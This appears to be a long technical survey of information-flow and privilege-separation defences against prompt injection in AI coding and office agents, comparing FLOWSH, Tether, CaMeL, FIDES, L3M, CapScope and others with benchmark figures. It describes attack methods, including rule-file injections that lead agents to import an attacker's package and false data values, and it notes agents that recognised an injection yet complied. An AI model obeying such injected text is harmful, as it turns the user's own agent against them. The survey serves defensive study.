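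Munir and colleagues tested how context affects the code written by ten open-weight models. When a code comment contained an insecure instruction, 77.4% to 92.3% of completions had a weakness of at least medium severity, depending on the model. In ordinary coding tasks without such comments, the range was 1.7% to 5.1%. The gap is too large to be an accident, but the comments may not account for all of it, because the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways. The models had only 3 to 13 billion parameters and ran without a harness, so we can infer little about Claude Code or Codex from these percentages.

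### Instruction files that lead to an attacker's package

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested the dependency case on complete agents. The researchers added text to otherwise ordinary instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which developers often download and share, to try to make the agent use an attacker's package in place of a well-known one. AIShellJack, an earlier test with altered instruction files, tried to get agents to run an attacker's commands directly, but here the attacker's code arrived through a program the user had asked for.

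The researchers replaced the malicious packages with harmless ones that only printed a message, and kept these on a private copy of the package registry. They tested eight agent frameworks and 13 models with human confirmation steps turned off. They counted how often the generated code imported the attacker's package, and how often it also ran successfully and triggered the message.

In the main test, which used the OpenHands framework with five open-weight models, the agents imported the package in 79.29% of cases and also ran it in 67.68%. The researchers had prepared the text with the same agent they then attacked, which favours the attacker, but the text also worked on products they had not prepared it for. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 imported the package in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on which package it replaced, and Cursor did so in up to 98%. The rate fell to 18.6% when agents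 had to refactor existing projects, although that figure comes from only 43 tasks. The researchers attribute the drop to the amount of other code in the context.

Within a single framework, more capable models tended to be more susceptible. Wang and colleagues think this is because these models follow instruction files more faithfully, which is what developers want.

The researchers also read Claude Code's logs for 87 tasks that called for NumPy, a standard numerical library. The attack succeeded in 27, and in three of those the agent identified the text as an injection but complied anyway. In 16 the agent recognised the attack and refused, and in 11 it used NumPy without comment. In the remaining 33, it first imported the attacker's package, then went back to NumPy when the import failed.

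A copying test would correctly treat those 33 final scripts as clean, even though the attacker had briefly controlled what the agent wrote. An exposure test would mark all 87 scripts as tainted, including the 60 that ended up harmless, but only if the harness labels the AGENTS.md instruction file as untrusted, which Bouras and colleagues recommend. If the harness treats that file as the user's own words, all 87 scripts count as clean, including the 27 that loaded the attacker's package.

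## Tracking taint through files, commands and sessions

Labelling the supplier's report as untrusted does little good unless the label carries over to everything the report influences. The agent saves its script in analyse.py, and the script produces a chart. Next week, the agent may open either file in a new conversation, with nothing in its context to suggest that the supplier's report influenced it. Several recent systems try to track this influence by monitoring commands at the operating-system level, where every file a program opens is visible, even if the agent never named it.

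FLOWSH, the label-tracking shell that Kim and colleagues built at Microsoft, fits the analyst's case most closely. It applies the exposure test to whole commands and stores the resulting labels on the files they leave behind.

### How labels combine

An integrity label in FLOWSH is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The two have an order, written T ⊑ U, with T below U. Information may move up the order freely, so trusted text can go into an untrusted file, but moving it down requires a check. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the lowest label that is at least as high as both:

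- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

Labels with an order and a join of this kind form a lattice, as in Denning's 1976 paper "A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow". "Untrusted" is at the top because the order ranks labels by how much they restrict, and untrusted data may influence fewer things. Combining trusted data with any untrusted data therefore gives an untrusted result, however much of the data is trusted.

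Confidentiality labels follow the same pattern. Each label is the set of people who may read the data, and the join is the intersection of the sets. If Ana, Ben and Carol may read one file and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carol may read data derived from both. FLOWSH gives each file an integrity label and a confidentiality label, and joins the two kinds separately.

Its policies check these labels before any action takes effect. The integrity policy applies the earlier rule about trusted inputs by requiring the label T on the context behind a request and on every argument that matters to it. The confidentiality policy allows data to leave only if every recipient is one of its permitted readers.

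In the configuration that Kim and colleagues tested, FLOWSH allows a network request without approval if nothing untrusted has influenced the command, or if the destination is allowed to read any confidential data the agent has opened. Under the first condition, the agent may send a confidential file to an outside accountant, since the decision presumably goes back to the analyst's own request. Under the second, an agent that has read a stranger's web page can still fetch other public pages. Once it has also opened the confidential file, it needs approval for any request to an address that isn't allowed to read that file. This policy doesn't catch a model that leaks a file by its own mistake, with no attacker involved. Users can catch such mistakes by removing the first condition, but more requests will then need approval.

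### The label of a command

Earlier work on labels for agents dealt mostly with tools whose effects are clear from the request, such as one that sends email. A harness can check such a request before carrying it out. It can't do the same for a shell command, because a short command may run a script that starts other programs, and nobody can reliably predict which files they will touch. FLOWSH therefore runs the command first, holds back its effects, and works out a label from what the command used.

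For a command c, the label is

ℓ(c) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(addresses contacted)

The first term is the label of the agent's context when it issued the command. The second matters only if the agent uses variables to stand for text that the harness has hidden from its model. Of the last two terms, one joins the labels of all files opened by the command or any program it started, and the other joins the labels of all network addresses they contacted.

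The analyst's script shows why the files need labels of their own. Suppose that the Python interpreter and its libraries carry the label T, and leave confidentiality aside:

1. On Monday, the conversation starts at T. The agent opens the supplier's report, which carries U, and the context becomes T ⊔ U = U.
2. The agent writes analyse.py, and the harness stores it with the label U. The project folder accepts untrusted files, so nobody has to approve anything. The agent runs the script, and the chart also gets U.
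3. On Tuesday, the analyst starts a new conversation, again at T, and asks the agent to run analyse.py.
4. The interpreter opens analyse.py. The command's label becomes T ⊔ U = U, although the agent itself has read nothing untrusted that day.
5. Suppose the script redraws the chart and also tries to change a settings file that the analyst's terminal executes whenever it opens. FLOWSH lets only commands at T change such protected files, so it holds the change for approval.
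6. Whatever the script prints comes back with the label U, and Tuesday's conversation becomes untrusted too.

If FLOWSH had tracked only the agent's context, Tuesday's command would have kept the label T in step 4, and the change to the settings file would have gone through.

The calculated labels can be wrong if the starting labels are wrong. The analyst saved the report with ordinary software, so the file has no stored label and gets a default that the user has chosen. In the evaluation, the default was untrusted and readable only by the user. But for Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, the researchers marked the task files as trusted before the agent began. If the analyst marked her whole project folder as trusted, the supplier's report would be labelled trusted too, and FLOWSH would carry that mistake over to everything the agent made from the report.

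Network addresses raise a similar difficulty, because FLOWSH gives one label to everything from an address, even a large site where thousands of strangers publish. The researchers labelled public package registries T and all other addresses U. If the supplier's report recommends a package, the context is already U, and FLOWSH stops the installation when it tries to write outside the project folder. But if the model picks the same package in a clean conversation, the package's code counts as trusted from then on, even though the registry may not have inspected it.

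### Watching files and the network

FLOWSH runs each command in a sandbox connected to the rest of the computer only through files and a monitored network channel. A small program inside the Linux kernel records every file the command opens. It identifies each file by its inode, the record the filesystem keeps for a file regardless of its name, so a file keeps its label even when a command opens it through a link with a different name.

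To be safe, the monitor counts opening a file for reading as reading all of it. Its records go into a buffer of limited size, and FLOWSH pauses the command when the buffer is three-quarters full so that the monitor can catch up. If the monitor still loses a record, FLOWSH treats the command as if it might have read any file and gives the command the highest label.

A command's file changes go into a separate layer on top of the real filesystem. While the command runs, it can read its changes, but no other program on the laptop can. When the command finishes, FLOWSH checks each changed file against the policy. If the policy allows all the changes, FLOWSH applies them. Otherwise, the user accepts or rejects the whole set.

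Kim and colleagues chose to keep or discard all of a command's changes together because applying only some of them can leave files inconsistent, for instance when a command renames a file and updates a setting that points to it. But if the analyst rejects the change to her terminal settings, FLOWSH also discards the new chart, and she has to ask the agent for a command that only creates the chart.

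A proxy checks each network request before sending it, rather than after the command ends, because nobody can take back data that a server has received. The check uses the command's label at that moment. Requests that only fetch a page also count as sending data, since the address can contain data. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents with read-only web access wrote to a public wiki and exchanged messages there. When the proxy blocks a request, the command continues without it, and the agent can ask the user for permission to retry.

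FLOWSH keeps the labels in extended attributes, which are small fields that Linux stores alongside a file. The labels survive a restart and apply to any later conversation that opens the file. A command in the sandbox cannot change them, because FLOWSH discards any label the command writes and substitutes its own. A file's name and contents have separate labels, since the agent can learn something from the name without opening the file.

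### Fewer approvals, and where they remain

The evaluation used the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench and 17 office tasks that the researchers wrote, such as answering questions from emails, planning a week and sorting bug reports. Eleven of the office tasks involve untrusted data, and the researchers made 19 attacks from these. Each attack is designed either to change a file that later runs code or to send confidential data to the attacker. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and attempted everything three times.

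The test makes the deliberately harsh assumption that the attacker completely controls the model's output once the malicious text reaches it. Real models refuse most injections, so the lax sandbox's failure in all 51 attack runs doesn't predict how often it would fail in practice. For FLOWSH, the assumption makes a good result more informative, because the model's refusals can't have contributed to it.

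The researchers compared FLOWSH with three ordinary sandboxes and with a simpler label system that treats the output of every shell command as untrusted and confidential. The lax sandbox allows everything, the standard one follows Claude Code's published settings, and the strict one forbids all changes to files and allows network access only to package registries. They tested each defence first with a perfect approver, who rejected exactly the actions that an attack had influenced, and then with no approver.

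| Defence | Office tasks completed, with approver | Approvals per completed office task | Office tasks completed, no approver | Successful attacks, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Simpler labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

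With an approver, FLOWSH cut approvals from 6.7 to 1.2 per completed office task, but the completion rate fell by about eight percentage points. The 6.7 figure is for a lax sandbox, which guarantees nothing, so the test required approval before every shell command. Someone who runs an agent in a lax sandbox has probably turned approvals off. The comparison therefore measures how many approval requests a user must answer to get the same assurance, and it assumes the user never tires of answering them.

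In 39 of the 45 attack runs where the malicious text reached the model, FLOWSH's first approval request was about the attack itself. That should help a real person notice the attack, although Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether the information FLOWSH can show leads people to better decisions.

On Terminal-Bench the reduction was larger, from 9.7 approvals per completed task to 0.4, while completion fell from 77.5% to 67.8%. This benchmark is a less demanding test of the labels because it contains no attacks and all the task files started out trusted and public. Some of the lost completions have little to do with taint. In 21 of FLOWSH's 86 failed runs, the task failed because it needed a server or virtual machine to keep running in the background, and FLOWSH ends every process when a command finishes.

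Without an approver, FLOWSH stopped all 40 attack runs but completed only 58.8% of office runs. It completed all 18 office runs that used only trusted data and all six that involved untrusted data but no confidential data, but only six of the 27 that involved both untrusted and confidential data. With an approver, it completed 21 of those 27, using about 2.5 approvals per completed task. No other ordinary office tasks needed approval, so the average of 1.2 combines tasks that needed none with tasks that needed several.

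The supplier's report is in the difficult group because it is untrusted and, by default, only the analyst can read it. The script could still draw a chart on her laptop without approval, because it needs no network access and writes to a folder that accepts untrusted files. A problem would arise if she asked the agent to post the chart to a shared website.

Without an approver, the standard sandbox completed more office runs than FLOWSH (76.5%) and did slightly better on Terminal-Bench. It failed to stop an attack in three runs, all of the same attack, which changed a file that a code editor uses to run tasks. A company with nothing very confidential on its machines might reasonably prefer the standard sandbox. But what it missed depended on its fixed lists of files and addresses. An attacker would find it harder to plan around FLOWSH, which based its decisions on what the command had read.

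FLOWSH is also slower. A single shell command took 412 to 982 milliseconds, compared with 61 to 78 in the lax sandbox. Most of the extra time went to processing the record of opened files and looking up their labels. Whole tasks took only 17% to 34% longer, because their total time also includes the model's thinking time. They also used 17% to 55% more tokens, partly because the model needs extra instructions about labels.

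### When everything becomes untrusted

FLOWSH is prone to overtainting because it treats each of a command's outputs as derived from all of its inputs, even unrelated ones. For files, it also ignores the order of reads and writes. If a script draws a chart from the analyst's own trusted sales figures and then opens the supplier's untrusted report to look up a date, FLOWSH marks the chart as untrusted, even though the script finished it before reading the report. Tracking data inside the program would avoid this but require a separate analysis for each programming language.

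The same problem is worse for an agent with long-term memory, which may carry notes from one conversation to the next. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents and works through an example. A conversation contains a preference the user stated (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an extract from a web page (untrusted and public). If the whole conversation has one label, that label is the join of the three, which is untrusted and secret. The agent then can't freely use even the user's preference.

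The proposed alternative is to label each remembered item separately. The system would divide the conversation into segments of known origin, extract the items worth remembering, and work out which segments support each one. It would then look for the lowest label at which the item stays valid and loses no more than a set amount of usefulness. If two labels qualify and neither is below the other, the system would keep both instead of joining them into a stricter label.

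This gives up some safety, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. A single label for the conversation never misses taint as long as incoming content is labeled correctly, but per-item labels are right only if the system also correctly identifies where each item came from. An attacker can write text that blurs the boundary between sources. Zou and colleagues accept that risk because a separate layer would still limit what the agent's tools can do. AgentKernel is a design supported by a security argument, and they report no experiment on how often its labels would be wrong.

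Working out which segments support an item is the same influence test, with the same trouble handling steps the agent left out. Finer labels wouldn't help with analyse.py anyway, because the script depends on the report.

The harness or operating system has to keep taint labels outside the model's context, however fine-grained they are. Otherwise, an injection that takes over the model could both cause an action and defeat the check that was supposed to stop it.

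### Endorsement

A join can change a label from trusted to untrusted, but not back. Changing it back requires endorsement, a deliberate relabeling after a check. Approving a change in FLOWSH allows that change without endorsing the file's contents. If the analyst approves the change to her terminal settings, FLOWSH applies it and labels the file U, so any later command that opens the file becomes untrusted. To endorse the file, she would have to relabel it with her own tools, outside the sandbox.

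An automatic check can endorse some values for the user, but an attacker who controls a value may also try to influence the check. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) builds on robust endorsement, a principle from programming-language research. Under this principle, the untrusted value may affect whether it passes the check, but not what the check expects or how it works.

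In one example, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds a forum post recommending one called termcolor. A component that has never seen that name uses trusted sources to work out what to expect, and ordinary code compares the name with the result. An attacker can make this check fail but can't get a name they chose through it. Asking a second language model whether the package is the right one would not be robust, because an attacker could invent a package name that reads like an argument for choosing it.

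Restricting a value's type does not stop an attacker from supplying a false value of that type. If an answer must be a package name, the attacker can't insert a paragraph of instructions but can still give the name of a malicious package. Seip and colleagues tested this kind of attack on 78 tasks, planting false values of the correct type, such as a lookalike sender's address in place of a colleague's. Against an unprotected agent using the model Qwen3.8-27B, the attack succeeded at least once in three tries on 43.6% of the tasks. It never succeeded against an agent with robust endorsement, which completed 50.9% of the tasks, compared with 53.4% for the unprotected agent.

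The protection reduced task completion much more in everyday work with no attacks. The protected agent completed 30.6% of one set of harmless tasks, compared with 58.3% for the unprotected agent, and 50.5% of another set, compared with 90.9%. Several of these tasks depended on information that the agent couldn't independently confirm. If somebody asks for a laptop that meets some condition, the seller's description is often the only evidence of whether it does. These agents worked by looking at a screen and clicking, so the figures don't apply directly to a coding agent, but a coding agent would face the same shortage of independent evidence.

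For the analyst, it depends on what needs endorsing. If the report suggests a package, the harness could check the name against a list that her company maintains. If it suggests leaving a discontinued product out of the growth figures, she has no trusted source to check that against and has to decide herself. Endorsing the whole of analyse.py would be harder still. Seip and colleagues' system endorses shell commands by splitting each one into parts and checking every part separately, but it rejects loops and any program it doesn't recognise, so very few useful scripts would pass.

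A trusted source can also be wrong. Seip and colleagues used GitHub as a reference for some checks because the tasks would otherwise have been impossible, but they conceded that outsiders could manipulate it.

### Two other monitors

Like FLOWSH, Tether, from Google DeepMind and Google, runs each command on a disposable layer and applies the changes only if its policy allows them. But it follows the data more closely, translating the low-level requests that a program makes to the operating system into 11 kinds of action, each with its own rule for moving labels (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, *Tether*, 2026). If the agent copies the supplier's report to another folder, the copy gets the report's label but the agent's context doesn't, because the model never saw the text. FLOWSH would return the output of the same command with the label U. When a program reads several files and writes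 one, Tether still can't tell which of them affected the output, so it assumes that they all did.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two sets of software and system-administration tasks. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Seventeen of those false alarms came from commands that open secret files without necessarily using their contents, such as a search through every folder.

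Tether would probably do worse than these numbers on unfamiliar work. The researchers repeatedly refined the policy against runs from the benchmarks, although they didn't use the descriptions of the attacks when setting the labels for each task. "Within scope" also excludes many runs, including those with background processes or database queries. The researchers classed 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other as beyond any monitor of this kind, because recognising the harm requires understanding what the agent wrote. For example, if a poisoned report led the agent to put a wrong formula in a file it was allowed to edit, no forbidden flow would occur and Tether would have nothing to block.

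The researchers proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that Tether's policy never lets secret data reach an outside address, along with six other properties. The proofs cover the abstract actions, but whether Tether translates a real program into the right actions has to be tested. The researchers' own attacking agent got past Tether in 40% of attempts at first and in none after three rounds of repairs.

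*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the labels inside the Linux kernel. It has the broader purpose of making agents follow a project's rules, such as running the tests after the last edit and before recording a change. An agent translates these rules from files such as AGENTS.md into a form the kernel can enforce. The agent can add restrictions as it works but can't loosen any that were in force before it started.

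That arrangement is convenient, but mistakes in the translation leave gaps in enforcement. In a test with 114 rule violations, ActPlane detected 77.2%, while three systems that monitor only the agent's tool calls detected 34% to 40%. Those three missed nearly all the violations hidden inside a script or program with an innocent-looking name. When Zheng and colleagues let the agent revise its rules once after seeing what they had missed, detection rose to 94.7%.

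Checking labels in the kernel slows programs only slightly. ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of recorded agent work and at most 8.4% to that of compiling Linux, a demanding job. By default its labels only accumulate, so it overtaints too. The suggested remedy is to start a fresh process that doesn't inherit the old labels. This is safe only if nothing untrusted reaches the new process another way, such as through instructions from the old one.

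For the analyst, it may matter more whether the labels on files survive a restart of the monitor. Kim and colleagues point out that neither the Tether paper nor the ActPlane paper describes how they do. Unless something preserves the labels, a new session on Tuesday could assign its own label to the analyse.py that the agent wrote on Monday.

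## Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

Once the analyst's agent has read the supplier's report, a label can only restrict what the agent does next. Several designs keep the report out of the acting model's context. A second model or an ordinary program reads it instead, and the designs differ mainly in how much that reader may pass to the acting model.

### One model with tools and one without

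In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and Willison assumed that it could start acting against the user at any moment. An ordinary software controller carries out the privileged model's requests and stores untrusted text in named variables.

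If the analyst asked such an assistant to summarise the supplier's report, it would work like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the report. The controller stores the text as VAR1 and returns only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the analyst reads the summary.

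An instruction hidden in the report could spoil the summary, but it couldn't reach the model that has the tools. Willison allowed one exception to the separation. If the quarantined model only picks from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its answer is one of them and then show it to the privileged model. Much of the later work builds on this exception.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that let untrusted text through would undo the protection. Text on the screen could also trick the user into doing what the assistant couldn't.

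Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding another flaw two years later. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to get the address from the notes, so anyone who can edit them may be able to substitute another one. The privileged model would then follow its original plan but send the document to the attacker.

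### Writing the program before reading the data

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs meant to stop untrusted input from triggering any consequential action once an agent has taken it in. In one, code-then-execute, the model writes a complete program from the user's request. The program can call tools and quarantined models, and it processes the untrusted data only when it runs.

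One example is an agent that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. The program already specifies the steps and the recipient, so an injection in the calendar can't add a step or send the email to someone else. The injection can still change the body of the email.

For the analyst, the agent would write analyse.py before anything opened the report, much as Tiwari and Williams propose for execute-only agents. The script can read the column headings when it runs, but something has to work out which column holds the revenue. Under code-then-execute, the script could ask a quarantined model and use the answer to look up the column. A wrong answer would give a wrong chart, but it couldn't add a line to the script, provided the script never treats the answer as code.

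The protection depends on keeping untrusted data from the model while it writes the program. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent called Baya that writes its program in a separate process with its own privileges. While writing, Baya can read the task, approved descriptions of a website's interface, and its own task folder. It cannot access websites, stored credentials or the harness's memory, and it tests the program with simulated responses.

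Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied their patterns to ten kinds of agent. For the software engineering agent, they recommended only the dual-model pattern, not code-then-execute. In the safest version they consider, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, for instance with names of at most 30 characters. The coding model sees which functions exist but gets no explanations or examples. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, and advise developers to build agents for specific applications.

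### CaMeL

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that Garby and colleagues examined, tackles the problem of Bob's address. As Willison explains, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. If a quarantined model extracts an address from an email, the interpreter records that the address depends on that email.

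Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this record against a policy. A policy might let the program read email freely but require the user's approval before it sends email to anyone other than a trusted recipient. But somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and users who get too many questions start approving everything.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) credits CaMeL with much better security than several simpler defences and "a comparatively modest utility cost". The comparison used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software. *Trident* (2026), which presents a rival system also called Trident, reports a rerun with GPT-4.1. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, while 34.1% succeeded against an unprotected agent. But without attacks, CaMeL completed only 42.3% of the tasks, compared with 82.5% for the unprotected agent. That is a large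 loss of utility, at least with this model and a setup in which one refused call ended the run.

CaMeL also protects less well against false data than against injected instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks that corrupted data values succeeded in 23.1% of cases against CaMeL with its normal policies and in 49.1% against an unprotected agent.

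### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model writes its whole program in advance, whereas Microsoft's FIDES chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable only if showing it would raise the context's label. The planner, which chooses the actions, might therefore see an email's trusted fields but only a variable name in place of its untrusted body. It can pass that variable to another tool without reading the contents.

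*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* distinguishes data-independent tasks from data-dependent ones. A task is data-independent if a single sequence of actions solves it for every possible value of the data, and data-dependent otherwise. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, since the same steps work whatever the emails contain. Creating a calendar event if one of them contains a meeting request is data-dependent.

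For data-dependent tasks, the planner can ask a quarantined model a question and specify the form of the answer. FIDES adds that form to the answer's label. The forms have an order based on how much information they can carry:

yes or no ⊑ a choice from a list ⊑ free text

A policy can then allow actions that depend on an untrusted yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit, and refuse actions that depend on untrusted free text. In the calendar example, the planner receives only the fact that an email asks for a meeting. A quarantined model extracts the date and guests into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planner reading it.

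In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES with its policy checks off, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and reading the injection. With the checks on, none succeeded. The checks also reduced task completion. FIDES completed between 41% and 59% of tasks, depending on the simulated environment, while the ordinary agent without checks completed between 70% and 99%. With the same checks, the ordinary agent's completion rate was about eight percentage points below that of FIDES on average. The gap grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model that was better at using variables.

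Those tests provide little evidence about restricted answers, because the researchers left out the mechanism that forces an answer into a given form. They had found that most of the tasks didn't need it. Some of the failures were also deliberate, because many banking tasks involve opening a file and following its instructions, which the policy forbids.

### Letting the reader use tools

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) object to the strict division between planning and reading. Their system, ELBA, has the agent write programs in Haskell, whose types specify what effects a program may have. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it goes beyond the permitted effects. The program can call the model again with whatever it has just read, so the agent can alternate between reading and acting.

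In ELBA, a subagent that reads untrusted data may keep its tools, but its label rises and the policy then restricts which tool calls it can make. When both systems enforced their policies, ELBA completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's 21 chat tasks as CaMeL did.

The models resisted all the standard attacks even without policies, so Zhou and colleagues tried a harsher test. They altered ELBA so that any subagent encountering an injection received the attacker's text as its entire prompt. Up to 42% of the 735 attacks on each model then succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. But the policies also blocked a good deal of legitimate work, reducing the number of tasks completed under attack from 494–558 per model to 294–351.

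### A reader with three possible answers

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, take the opposite approach and make the reader's answers as small as they can. L3M is an agent harness from Amazon, written in the language Lean. In their example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write:

1. The agent doesn't open the report. It calls a small program, which fetches the page and starts a new subagent with no network access and no access to the project.
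2. The program gives the subagent the page and one question, such as whether the report describes a new fault in the parser (the part of the software that interprets its input).
3. The program converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". Any other reply counts as "unclear", as does a crash or a timeout.
4. Only that word reaches the agent, and the subagent shuts down.

A choice among n possible answers carries at most log₂ n bits, so each call can pass on at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Even an injection that takes over the subagent completely can only choose which of the three words it returns. The total grows with the number of calls, so ten questions can carry 15.8 bits, enough to choose among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of answers. These limits hold only if the timing of a call and the way it fails reveal nothing further.

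For analyse.py, a reader like this could answer the agent's questions about whether the figures are in thousands or all four quarters are present, and the agent could write the script accordingly. Text in the report couldn't pass a package name or a formula to the agent, because none of the three words can express either. A claim that auditors had already checked the totals wouldn't reach the agent unless it asked about that, but then a false "yes" might be enough to make it leave out its own check. The designer therefore has to choose the questions as carefully as the answers.

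Three words are too few to pass on a column name. The script could look for the headings itself, or the designer could let the reader give a column's position. With 20 columns, the position would carry up to log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes a general version in which the reader may return several restricted types of data but never free text. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), the reader may return free text, but only if the user approves it.

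The harness would also have to keep the script's error messages out of the agent's context, since they might quote the report. Eisenach and colleagues warn that the pattern is optional and does not protect an agent that also opens the page directly.

L3M also applies W^X to agents' powers when they build software. One agent writes and compiles a program but cannot run it, and a second agent runs the program but cannot change it. The second agent receives the program with a hash, a fingerprint of its exact bytes, so any later change can be detected. An injection that reaches the first agent can still produce harmful code, but that code runs only if it is handed over to the second agent.

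Handing analyse.py to a second agent would achieve little if that agent ran it with all of the analyst's privileges. In L3M, the second agent runs the program without network access and lets it write only to a new output folder. The first agent needs a sandbox too, because compiling can itself run code.

### CapScope: permissions fixed before reading

CapScope, the harness that Bouras and colleagues built, determines what the task needs before any agent reads a file, and then gives each agent only part of that. The acting model can still read untrusted text.

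A separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files and folders, but not their contents, and predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as the maximum for the whole task. Each permission is a pair, written Cap[e, φ], where e is a type of effect (reading, writing or executing) and φ is a test that the details of the tool call must pass. For example, a write permission might cover one folder, and an execute permission one test command.

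The main agent, called the orchestrator, then gives subtasks to other agents. When it requests permissions for a subagent, CapScope grants only those that fall within the ceiling. If C′ is the set of requested permissions and D is the ceiling, the subagent gets

C″ = {c′ ∈ C′ : c′ ⪯ c for some c ∈ D}

where c′ ⪯ c means that c′ permits the same type of effect as c and nothing outside its scope. CapScope checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it. The agents cannot alter those permissions, which the harness stores outside their contexts.

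In a typical repair, one subagent runs the tests and another edits the source code. Suppose the test output contains an injected request to change a security key in an ordinary source file. A single policy for the whole task can't block this change, because the repair requires editing source files. CapScope blocks it because the subagent that read the test output has no permission to write.

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They put injections in five places (a README, an AGENTS.md file, a skill file, a source comment and test output) and ran each combination of project and place three times under each of four sets of rules, for 300 runs. The injections were instructions to take ordinary-looking actions that the repair didn't need, and each action left a harmless marker that the researchers could count.

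| Rules | Runs with the injected effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for each task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference because none of the injected actions looked dangerous enough to be on it. Setting a policy for each task in advance prevented some of the effects, but the drop was much larger with separate permissions for each agent. The model's own judgement can't explain that drop, because the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs under CapScope.

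All three remaining effects came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues give two ways an injection can still succeed. A subagent may have wider permissions than it needs, or the injected text may influence how the orchestrator describes a subtask, so that the subagent gets the permission the attacker wants. In both cases, the action must fall within the ceiling.

CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the source code. In two others, the agent running the tests proposed the right edit, but the proposal never reached the agent that could make it. The other three passed their tests but ran out of time. The mean time was more than double the mean without restrictions, partly because agents kept retrying actions that CapScope had blocked. The evaluation used only one model and five small projects, so it can't show how well the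 predictions would work in a large or unfamiliar codebase.

CapScope has another limit that matters more for generated code. It checks the command that starts a program but not what the program does next, so an allowed test runner still executes the project's own code. Bouras and colleagues say CapScope therefore needs a sandbox as well. The same limit applies to analyse.py. To draw the chart, the agent needs permission to write the script and run it with Python. If the same agent has read the supplier's report, anything the report leads it to put in the script will run under that permission.

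### When the text decides the task

The main objection to this separation is that some tasks depend on the content of the untrusted text. An agent can't fix a reported bug, for example, without knowing what is in the report. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that a plan made before reading can't use what the agent learns later, unless the system allows replanning or some restricted feedback. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls these tasks the deepest open problem for such defences.

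*Trident* measures how serious the problem is with a new benchmark, ReplanInject. Of its 45 tasks, 43 leave part of the plan to untrusted content, which also contains the attacks. CaMeL and FIDES were secure on tasks like these mainly because they did very little. With GPT-4.1 and no attack, CaMeL completed 7.4% of the tasks and FIDES 4.4%. No attack succeeded in any of CaMeL's 1,215 runs, which included runs without attacks. But in 574 of them, its policy refused a call that contained nothing from an attacker, only because the call depended on untrusted data.

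Trident measures the influence of untrusted text instead of forbidding it. It has three models. One plans and never reads untrusted text, another reads it but has no permissions, and the third writes the rules from trusted information alone. The planner can send the reader questions with a limited range of answers, and each answer uses up part of a budget. A yes or no uses one bit, and a choice among k categories uses log₂ k bits. A second budget covers what the planner learns from whether its requests succeed. If the two budgets are β and σ bits, an attacker can cause at most 2^(β+σ) different courses of action, with the models' random choices and the user's decisions held fixed. Trident's designers checked the proof of this limit in Lean.

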